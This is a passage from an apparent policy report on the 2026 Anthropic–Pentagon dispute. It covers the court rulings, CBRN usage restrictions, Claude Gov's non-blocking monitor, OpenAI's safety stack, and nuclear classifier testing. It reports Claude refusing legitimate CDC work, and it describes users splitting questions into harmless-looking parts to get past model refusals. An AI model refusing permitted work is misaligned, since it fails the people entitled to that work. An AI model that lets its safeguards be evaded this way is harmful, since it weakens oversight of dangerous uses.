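Amodei's argument was mainly about Claude's reliability. He told Michael that, based on Claude's training and testing, Anthropic did not consider it safe for either use. A mistake in lethal autonomous warfare could have grave consequences, and in surveillance Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In a January 15 email, he wrote that the company's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise.

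Any defense supplier might give a similar warning about the limits of its product, and such a warning no longer applies once the product improves. But Anthropic also had moral reasons for its position. It told the court that removing the restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values", and Amodei said publicly that AI could in some cases undermine democratic values. The Pentagon could reasonably take this as a judgment on its conduct as well as a warning about the product.

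The reliability argument would have been a weak defense of a CBRN ban. Unreliability is a good reason not to use a model to select targets, but it makes a model's advice about pathogens less dangerous. Anthropic would have had to defend the ban by pointing to the harm a competent model could do.

Michael set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He objected that Anthropic's terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law" and called them an attempt to gain an "operational veto". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a conservative think tank, made the same argument, though he accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He argued that a company cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations", because the people who set the terms of war should be accountable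 to the public.

The concern behind this argument is legitimate, since a commander who plans around a model needs to know that it will be available. But "veto" is a poor description of a contractual restriction that Anthropic could not enforce. Lin found that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The telephone proposal was closer to a veto, though without it the Pentagon would have faced a ban with no exceptions.

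Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. It is unclear whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or how well Claude would perform. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

### The ultimatum and the designations

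Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, said that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". The government did not dispute her account. Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because together they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

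Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if it was unrelated to their military work. Agencies began to comply within hours. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, soon sent the company stop-work orders.

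Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3 under two statutes: Section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces, which dates from a 2010 defense bill, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic received the notice on March 4. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

On March 9, Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation, along with the orders from Trump and Hegseth, in the California district court. The same day, it challenged the designation under the 2018 act in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

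### Two courts and two statutes

Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Some of the evidence came from Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for treating the company as a risk. Lin also noted that the usage restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had praised Claude and granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance.

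The government's technical case had meanwhile become much weaker. In a March 17 declaration, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" future model. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every new model and decides when to deploy it. She also faulted the process because Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating with the company, although Pentagon regulations assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence.

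Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from punishment for its criticism but did not require the Pentagon to accept the company's restrictions. She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a national-security risk. The judges noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judges also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use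 in an overseas military operation.

| Question | District court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did the designation rest on? | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage | Yes, the Pentagon had enough support for that conclusion |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential |
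| Did Anthropic have a fair chance to respond? | No, it was entitled to notice beforehand | Yes, it received prompt notice and could contest the decision |

The disagreement stems partly from the statutes' different wording. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin did not think a stubborn supplier fit that description. Under the 2018 act, which refers to "any person", the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary.

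But the constitutional protections are the same under both statutes, and the judges disagreed about what those protections required and about what had happened. Some of the timing supports the majority's view of the Pentagon's motive. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he tied the threat to the contract term. Lin replied that he made the threat only after the press had begun covering the dispute. Her case also had stronger evidence of punishment, because a contract dispute does not explain why Hegseth would forbid contractors to buy Claude for unrelated civilian work.

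The courts disagreed about whether a chance to respond after the decision was enough for fair process. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting before hearing objections. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit on June 4 that it had received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration, three months after the designation took effect.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. At the oral argument in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her dissent concerned the 2018 act's definition of a supply chain risk. According to the summary in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of civil rights cases, she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition. The summary is almost certainly missing a "not",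 since otherwise she would have had little reason to disagree with the majority on that point.

### Claude leaves the classified networks

In early March, before the courts had ruled, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation, but she expressly allowed the Pentagon to move to other AI companies in the meantime.

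The designation under the 2018 act also stayed in force, because on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case was pending. According to Clearinghouse, the judges gave more weight to the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war than to one company's financial losses. So Michael could still write on X, days after Lin's August ruling, that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, as the Milwaukee Sun reported in *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

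The Pentagon's chief technology officer confirmed that 90 percent of the department's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models by September 10, according to Constantin (2026) in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The next day, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department expected to move the rest by October. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, but they no longer applied to the work the Pentagon had moved to other models.

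The Pentagon may not have cut ties with Anthropic completely. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April, but she did not describe the terms. At the time, the department was removing Anthropic's older models elsewhere.

Anthropic's refusal could have cost it far more than its Pentagon contracts. The company estimated that the designation and the wider boycott, if they took full effect, would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions. Lin's injunction limited the damage,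 but a smaller supplier might have gone out of business before getting one.

### Could a CBRN safeguard count as a supply chain risk?

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning about built-in restrictions could matter a great deal for restrictions involving CBRN weapons, although Anthropic's two red lines have little to do with those weapons. A model's training could lead it to refuse to help a Pentagon scientist with lawful defensive research on pathogens or nerve agents, and the majority treated refusals of government requests as support for the designation.

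Other suppliers could face the same problem. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards, so its models may also refuse something the Pentagon wants. The ruling gives the Pentagon a strong position if it ever demands that a company remove a CBRN safeguard, though it doesn't make every refusal a supply chain risk, because the majority relied on several facts together, including the contract dispute. A supplier would be safer if it agreed with the Pentagon in advance on what its model would refuse. Michael objected to terms that go beyond the law, so a ban on making biological weapons, which the law already forbids, would probably meet less resistance than a ban on all nuclear weapons work.

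CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. CCIA, a computer and communications trade association, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He argues that Congress's own words show it had different threats in mind.

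On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive". It also argues that Hegseth failed to give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's.

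Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the full court is willing to overrule its panels on such questions. Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November and recorded no settlement.

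A win for Anthropic could let defense contractors use Claude in their Pentagon work again. It would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or to accept the two restrictions if it did.

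## What makes a government customer keep to the terms?

Anthropic's lawsuits concerned its right to insist on a restriction, but even a restriction the customer has accepted does little unless the software stops a forbidden use or somebody notices it. The only safeguard in Claude Gov known to be able to stop a forbidden use is the model's training to refuse. OpenAI says its models at the Pentagon have stronger protections, but the government blacked out the contract section most likely to confirm them.

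Suppose the analyst from the earlier example asks how a foreign program's engineers could fix a failing step in making a chemical weapon, and the agency's terms forbid any help of this kind. Some safeguards could block the answer, but others would take effect only after the analyst had read it.

### Trained refusals

Refusal training is especially valuable for secret work because a model can refuse a request without anyone having to read it. The trained refusals stay with the model wherever it runs, even on a classified network that the developer cannot access.

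Model refusals are also imprecise, because the model cannot verify from the conversation alone who the analyst is or what the agency's contract permits. An analyst who splits the question into harmless-looking parts may get an answer, while a scientist with a good reason to ask may be refused. Legitimate work was refused in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the standard commercial version of Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make it usable for the CDC's mission. Refusals can therefore restrain officials as well as private users, but only until the company agrees to loosen them.

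The Pentagon can find out what a Claude model refuses before deploying it, because the Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new model with prompts that mimic real tasks. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. If a model refused to answer too many questions about nerve agents, the Pentagon could decline to approve it or ask for a different one.

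Once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the model stays the same until a newly trained one replaces it. Its refusals do not weaken over time, but Anthropic cannot quickly fix a refusal that users have learned to get around.

### Do government models keep their CBRN refusals?

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes training Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of its commercial models, toward the values in "Claude's constitution", a document that sets out how the model should behave. During training, the model uses the document to criticize and revise its own answers. The constitution includes a few hard constraints, and Fortune (2026) reported that one of them forbids Claude ever to give meaningful help with bioweapons attacks. Anthropic also reports deploying Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5.

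Claude Gov may not have had the same training. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is written for "mainline, general-access Claude models", and Anthropic says that some models for specialized uses "don't fully fit" it. The passage does not name Claude Gov, but a model restricted to people in classified environments is clearly not general-access. Anthropic promises only to keep evaluating how such models can meet the constitution's "core objectives".

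An Anthropic spokesperson said that models deployed to the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. The spokesperson added that Anthropic did not offer specialized customers an alternative constitution "at this time", and that government users still had to follow the usage policy. Anthropic may therefore train Claude Gov on the ordinary constitution with some parts relaxed, or on other material. The first Claude Gov models were in use by March 2025, before this version of the constitution existed.

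There are reasons to think that Claude Gov kept the refusals most relevant to CBRN weapons. When Anthropic announced the models, it said they had undergone the same safety testing as its other Claude models. It has acknowledged fewer refusals only for classified material, military operations and threat analysis, and it has never advertised help with making weapons. But a developer can give two models the same test and accept different results. Anthropic does not appear to have published a system card (a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) for Claude Gov, so outsiders cannot compare it with the other Claude models.

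Claude Gov probably still refuses a plain request to design a biological weapon. Its response to an analyst who asks how soon a foreign weapons program might succeed is harder to predict, because that is threat analysis, one of the areas where Anthropic deliberately made the model more willing to answer.

### A monitor that blocks nothing

A classifier could catch the question even if the model would answer it, but making one that catches the right questions takes work. Anthropic released its commercial model Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, which also blocked harmless requests. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out which benign uses were exempt, asked experts for comments and retrained it on new examples. The company checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful biology and "dual-use" research, which can serve both defense and attack. Such a classifier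 would often interrupt a military laboratory working on vaccines or detectors, so a government customer has a legitimate reason to want it adjusted or removed.

Claude Gov has a much weaker safeguard. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that it has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene or affect the model's behavior.

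Someone in the government or at a contractor can presumably read the scores, but the court's order does not identify that person or mention any duty to read them. If an inspector checked, the record could help identify the analyst, which might deter a careful employee from asking. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic cannot enforce technologically.

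Much of this evidence comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had an interest in stressing how little control it had, because the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage Claude. In April it also told the appeals court in Washington that it could not see into a deployed model and had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). But the government runs these systems and did not rebut Ramasamy's account, so the findings are reliable. They helped Anthropic show that it could not sabotage the Pentagon's software, but they also mean it could not police its own terms.

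Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. According to The Intercept, he said he did not know whether Claude had been used. If Anthropic cannot find out whether its model was used in a widely reported strike, it is very unlikely to learn that a single analyst has asked the model about chemistry.

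Anthropic could still ask its partners how the military was using Claude, but the Pentagon held one such question against the company. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the question had worsened Anthropic's "hostile posture." That response gives suppliers a reason not to ask such questions, even if they depend on them to enforce their terms.

The Pentagon may not be well prepared to do the checking itself. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, describes a 2022 review of how contractors followed the department's principles for responsible AI. The review, by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, found that the department lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to assess compliance and depended on vendors to monitor themselves. The Pentagon may have improved since then, and the review concerned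 its own principles, not a company's usage policy. But if the Pentagon left monitoring to the vendor of Claude Gov, which cannot monitor anything, nobody would do it.

The volume of use makes manual checks even harder. By May 2026, more than 1.3 million Pentagon employees had written tens of millions of prompts in five months, according to the department's figures in Warren's July letter. Inspectors could read only a tiny sample, and they would need software to choose it.

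### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI presented its February 2026 agreement as a solution to this problem. It said it had stayed out of classified work earlier because its safeguards were not ready. In OpenAI's design, the Pentagon reaches the models only through the cloud, and the company runs the "safety stack", the software protections around them. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, including by running and updating classifiers.

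| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's stated design for the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Fewer than in commercial Claude | OpenAI supplies no models without safety training |
| Classifiers | A monitor records risk scores but cannot block | OpenAI runs and updates them |
| What the company can see | No prompts and no risk scores | Enough to verify its red lines |
| Company's role after deployment | It can respond to feedback and offer a new model | Cleared engineers and safety researchers stay involved |
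| Main evidence | Court findings that the government did not rebut | OpenAI's own announcement |

If the design works as OpenAI describes it, a classifier could block the analyst's question or flag it to an OpenAI employee with a security clearance. If analysts found a way around the classifier, the company could update it without waiting for a new model.

OpenAI does not say that it uses the design this way. None of the red lines it promises to verify concerns CBRN weapons. It says the safety stack covers "these principles and others", which could include a CBRN rule, but it does not name one. It also does not say whether its classifiers block a request or only report it.

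The restriction to the cloud is in the contract as well as the announcement, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which reports that OpenAI's models may run only in "cloud networks". OpenAI's main argument for the restriction is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The restriction doesn't by itself prevent CBRN misuse, because a chemist can read an answer from the cloud as easily as from a local machine. It helps prevent such misuse only if OpenAI can inspect what passes through the cloud.

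It is unclear how much OpenAI can inspect. In the national security principles it published in July, the company accepted that it may have a limited view of what customers do in highly sensitive settings. That is hard to reconcile with its confident claim of independent verification five months earlier. OpenAI may be able to verify use on most of the Pentagon's networks but not the most secret ones, or it may see summary reports without the prompts behind them.

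The "System Oversight" section of the February 27 contract could answer this question, but the government redacted all of it. The section might give OpenAI access to logs and a right to investigate misuse, or leave both to the Pentagon. Its existence does show that the two sides put some arrangement for oversight in writing.

### Company staff on site

The released documents support OpenAI's use of cleared employees better than any other part of its design. OpenAI promises that its engineers will work alongside the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". An engineer who helps a chemical defense unit set up its software would learn what the unit wants from the model, and might recognize a forbidden project even if each prompt looked innocent on its own.

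But according to The Intercept, the contract assigns the engineers to help government employees install and use the system. The passages it quotes do not mention policing the customer or the safety researchers. An engineer assigned to help a customer may be slow to report that customer. Secrecy rules could also prevent the engineer from describing the problem to managers without the right clearance.

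Users also far outnumber the staff on site. The staff could notice a long project with its own team and budget, but they would probably never hear about the analyst's single question.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI's promise not to supply the Pentagon with "guardrails off" models is hard to reconcile with P00003, the disputed version of its contract. The company's deliverables in that document included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". The models were for "national security problem sets", which the document did not describe.

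OpenAI says it rejected that wording in a draft. The Justice Department lawyer had confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Days later, the lawyer told The Intercept that it was "not the final version". The lawyer said the government would provide the correct version but gave no date. That version does not appear to have become public.

Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to Michael, also suggested that the document might be a draft but was not sure what it was. He promised to explain fully how the Pentagon came to release it, but later stopped replying.

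The denials differ in scope, and only OpenAI has said that it never accepted the phrase. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if the February 27 contract had replaced an earlier version that contained it. The lawyer's statement that the document was not final does not specify which words changed.

OpenAI's account is plausible, and nothing released so far disproves it. But both sides signed some version of P00003, so a final text must exist, and publishing one paragraph of it would probably end the dispute. The redacted section on "Mission Models" in the later contract suggests that OpenAI did agree to work on special models for national security, however often those models refuse requests.

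Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have meant, more narrowly, a model that ranks targets for drone strikes, which a military may lawfully do but the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to do, while still refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent. But the quoted definition makes no exception for CBRN weapons or any other subject, so even if the Pentagon meant to keep those refusals, its proposed wording did not require OpenAI to keep them.

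### Ending the contract

A company that discovers a breach can threaten to end the contract, as OpenAI says it could. Ending the contract is useful mainly as a deterrent, because it doesn't undo a breach in which an analyst has already read the model's answer.

How well a supplier's threat to leave over a breach deters a government customer depends on how much the customer needs the product. Early in 2026 the Pentagon would have found it hard to lose Claude. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used it in the bombing of Iran even after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered its removal, according to The Intercept. By May the department had agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks, so it could replace a supplier that left over a breach with one that had accepted looser terms.

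Cutting off a military customer could also be difficult. Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model, so it would have to rely on the Pentagon or a contractor to remove it. During the negotiations Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. President Trump nevertheless warned Anthropic to be helpful during the phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences", and Hegseth had already threatened to compel the company to provide Claude without its restrictions. Neither man carried out his threat, but a company considering such a step in wartime would have to take these threats seriously.

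OpenAI may be in a stronger position because it runs part of the system. If it controls the servers or the safety stack, it may be able to block one office or one kind of request without ending the whole contract. The redacted oversight section may cover whether it has the right to do so.

### What Congress and the public can see

If neither the software nor the company can enforce a restriction, outsiders might still do so by embarrassing the agency, cutting its budget or changing the law. But they first need to know what the restriction is, and members of Congress have so far had trouble finding out.

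Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth in March 2026 and again in July, when she asked for the eight companies' contracts. In the July letter, she also complained that the Pentagon had not told Congress or the public what testing and safeguards it had in place. She asked how the department compares the accuracy of different models before choosing one, and wanted answers by July 20, unclassified as far as possible.

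Her question about safeguards covers only mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the July letter never mentions CBRN weapons. The full contracts would reveal any CBRN clause, but the Pentagon could fully answer the safeguards question without mentioning one. Congress seems to have focused on those two restrictions because Anthropic's public dispute made them famous.

The form of the contracts adds to the secrecy. The Pentagon's prototype agreements fall outside the ordinary procurement rules, so they do not have to be disclosed on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site, according to the journalist Jack Poulson. He adds that the administration has begun to phase out anonymous access to the federal procurement database, which had been the main public source on military AI contracts. That database gives few details of each contract's purpose and omits classified contracts,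 as Toh and Ayoub point out.

Freedom-of-information requests can produce the text of the terms, as The Intercept's lawsuit did. But the law has broad exemptions for trade secrets and commercial information as well as for classified material. A clause about how a company's classifier works could fall under either exemption, so the passages that matter most for enforcement are among the easiest to withhold.

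Toh and Ayoub call the result a "triple black box". The legal scholar Ashley Deeks had already described a double black box, in which agencies do secret work with AI that is hard to understand. Depending on private companies adds a third layer, because the companies treat their products and contracts as confidential.

The government's own rules did little to correct this. Under a 2024 national security memorandum, agencies had to keep inventories of their high-impact uses of AI but did not have to share the inventories with Congress. Officials could waive the required risk controls for a year at a time and renew the waivers indefinitely. As of March 2026, according to Toh and Ayoub, the Trump administration was still considering how to revise the memorandum.

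One proposal is for agencies to publish unclassified summaries of high-impact systems that link to the contracts and explain how each agency manages the risks. Another is to build on the AI Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senator Peter Welch that would require the Pentagon to assess risks every year. Neither proposal specifically addresses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but a summary could state whether a model still refuses to help make them. This would reveal almost nothing about military operations.

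Whenever an agency obtains an exception to a company's CBRN ban or asks for a model with weaker CBRN refusals, Congress could require it to report to lawmakers the details too sensitive to publish. A similar requirement for autonomous weapons is a partial precedent. Since 2025 the Pentagon has had to report waivers of its autonomous weapons directive to the congressional defense committees, including its reasons and how long each waiver lasts.

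## How do health agencies and nuclear laboratories get access to restricted work?

Public-health scientists, weapons designers and officials who test AI models for dangerous knowledge may all ask a model similar questions. Only the designers clearly need a company to lift its weapons ban, while the scientists and testers mainly need a model that will answer questions its safeguards would normally block. Anthropic arranged this kind of access for a US health agency in 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with the government's nuclear laboratories. In 2026 the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic disrupted the company's work with health agencies and nuclear laboratories.

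### The refusals at the CDC

After the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, Anthropic and its partners arranged for the agency to use Claude "in a manner appropriate to the CDC's mission and expertise", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

Judge Rita Lin took that phrase from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. She did not name the subjects that Claude had refused to discuss. Biology is the most likely, but this is an inference based on the CDC's work with dangerous pathogens and the tighter biological safeguards that Anthropic put on its best commercial model in May 2025.

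*Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, a post on the forum LessWrong that summarizes Ramasamy's declaration, also describes the fix only in general terms, saying that Anthropic worked to give the CDC a version with fewer guardrails. Anthropic may have loosened the classifiers around the commercial model just for the CDC, or it may have moved the agency to a different model, such as Claude Gov, which it agreed in August 2025 to offer to civilian agencies.

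Changing a deployed model's guardrails would take much more work than adjusting a classifier. In the same declaration, Ramasamy compared changing the guardrails to changing a cake after the restaurant has served it, when the kitchen would have to bake another one. A classifier is separate software, so a company that runs its own service can adjust it for one customer without changing the model.

The CDC seems to have waited a while for a fix. Ramasamy said that Anthropic acted promptly once it learned of the problem. But in an email to the Pentagon, sent in December 2025 or later, the company described the issue as "now almost resolved". Such a delay may not matter much for routine research, but it could be serious during an outbreak.

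The CDC may have soon lost its new access. After President Trump's February 27, 2026 order that agencies stop using Anthropic's technology, the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, announced that it would disable its enterprise version of Claude. On March 2 it told employees to find alternatives. Lin's order does not mention what happened to the CDC's version.

### How the Pentagon and the courts used the case

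The Pentagon was not involved in the CDC's problem but used it as an argument against Anthropic. Under Secretary Emil Michael discussed the problem in both of his sworn declarations in March 2026, and government lawyers referred to it repeatedly in their briefs.

If Claude can refuse a disease agency's legitimate request, it is reasonable to worry that it could also refuse one from a military laboratory trying to identify a nerve agent. But the comparison is imperfect, because the CDC was using a product built for the general public, while the Pentagon mostly used Claude Gov, which refuses less and which the Pentagon could test before deploying.

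Lin treated the episode as an ordinary customer problem. She found no evidence in the record that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously, or even negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution.

The D.C. Circuit, which upheld the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic, gave such refusals much more weight. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority, which read the 2018 supply chain law as covering the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, even with good intentions. The majority wrote that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

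On that reading, it does not help Anthropic much that the refusals the CDC encountered came from a safety measure or that the company fixed them. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in her dissent that "manipulate" meant deceptive and subversive acts, and that Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Lin's account fits the facts of the CDC case better, because the agency reported a problem and got help with it. The majority's answer depends on the broader wording of the 2018 law, which makes the motive for a safeguard largely irrelevant.

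### An exception or an adjustment?

The CDC wanted access for public-health work. Anthropic's policy already allowed such work, but the safeguards were blocking some of it. When a company loosens those safeguards, its weapons ban stays in force, so a CDC scientist who used the less restricted model to design a weapon would still break the rules. An exception to the ban changes the rules, but it is of little use if the model still refuses.

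| Work | Does the company's weapons ban forbid it? | What the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| A health agency plans its response to an outbreak | No | Looser safeguards, if the model refuses |
| A defensive laboratory studies an altered pathogen | Possibly, because Anthropic's policy forbids certain alterations | Looser safeguards, and perhaps an exception |
| An official tester checks whether a model reveals weapons knowledge | Not if the purpose is testing | The company's agreement, and often a model with safeguards removed |
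| A nuclear laboratory works on a warhead | Yes, under Anthropic's and OpenAI's public policies | An exception, and a model that will answer |

Defensive research is the hardest case to classify. The law permits some of it, but a scientist studying how a pathogen might become more dangerous asks the same questions an attacker would. If the company removes a filter for that scientist, the model may also answer questions that the contract still forbids. Adjusting a filter can therefore have much the same practical effect as granting an exception, although nobody has agreed to one. The extent of that effect depends on how narrowly the company loosens the filter and whether anyone reviews what the scientist does with the model.

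### Testing Claude's nuclear knowledge

Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in April 2024. The NNSA is the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US nuclear stockpile and tries to stop other countries and groups from acquiring nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Axios reported that NNSA experts had questioned Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment to find out whether it would reveal information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

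A company cannot do this test properly by itself. Much of what makes an answer dangerous is classified, so Anthropic's ordinary staff could not know whether Claude had revealed something important or something that only sounded important. The NNSA's experts could compare the answers with what the government knows. The detailed results also stayed secret because of this classification.

The stated purpose of the testing was to measure a risk, so the arrangement did not allow the NNSA to use Claude in weapons work. Anthropic announced its exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis two months after the testing began, but kept its ban on designing weapons.

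In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so the NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could share. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on artificial conversations.

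In those tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the questions about nuclear weapons and did not flag any of the harmless ones. Anthropic reported an overall accuracy of 96 percent and had already started using the classifier on Claude's traffic. In real conversations, it flagged some discussions of events in the Middle East, which Anthropic found to be false alarms when it reviewed them in context. These errors suggest that the perfect score on harmless questions was partly due to the artificial test set.

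This project tightened the safeguards for Anthropic's general customers and gave no agency new permissions. It may not protect against misuse by government users at all, because the monitoring on Claude Gov cannot block answers.

### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories responsible for US nuclear weapons, would all use the model in their work.

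Most of the purposes OpenAI listed were civilian or defensive, such as basic science, treating disease, protecting the power grid and detecting biological and cyber threats. It also listed the laboratories' nuclear security program, which it described as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide. For that program, it promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances.

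This is close to case-by-case approval and a more specific commitment on nuclear work than any in the published passages of OpenAI's 2026 Pentagon contract. But the announcement did not cover who would make the final decision if the company and a laboratory disagreed, or whether OpenAI would recheck a project after approving it.

OpenAI also left the boundary of "nuclear security" unclear. A Los Alamos scientist might want help modeling how a component of an old warhead ages. The answer could make the weapon safer to store, which fits OpenAI's description. It could also help keep the warhead ready for use, which is hard to separate from developing or using weapons, both of which OpenAI's policy banned at the time. The review was presumably meant for questions like this one, but OpenAI did not say how it would answer them.

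OpenAI said publicly in 2026 that it would supply the Pentagon only through the cloud so that it could run its own safeguards. At Los Alamos, the model runs on the laboratory's own machine, Venado, so the company probably depends more on the initial review and on its cleared researchers.

OpenAI and Los Alamos had already worked together on biology. In July 2024, they announced a study of whether a model with vision and voice features could help people carry out standard laboratory tasks safely. Like the NNSA's tests of Claude, the study was partly meant to measure risk, since a model that helps novices with ordinary laboratory work might also help those who intend harm.

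In July 2025, Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, expanded access to an enterprise version of Claude to as many as 10,000 staff. Anthropic named nuclear deterrence among the fields it would support. That is broader than the NNSA's safety testing and could include anything from reading policy papers to studying warheads. Anthropic did not announce a nuclear exception to its weapons ban with the expansion.

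### The stop-work orders of 2026

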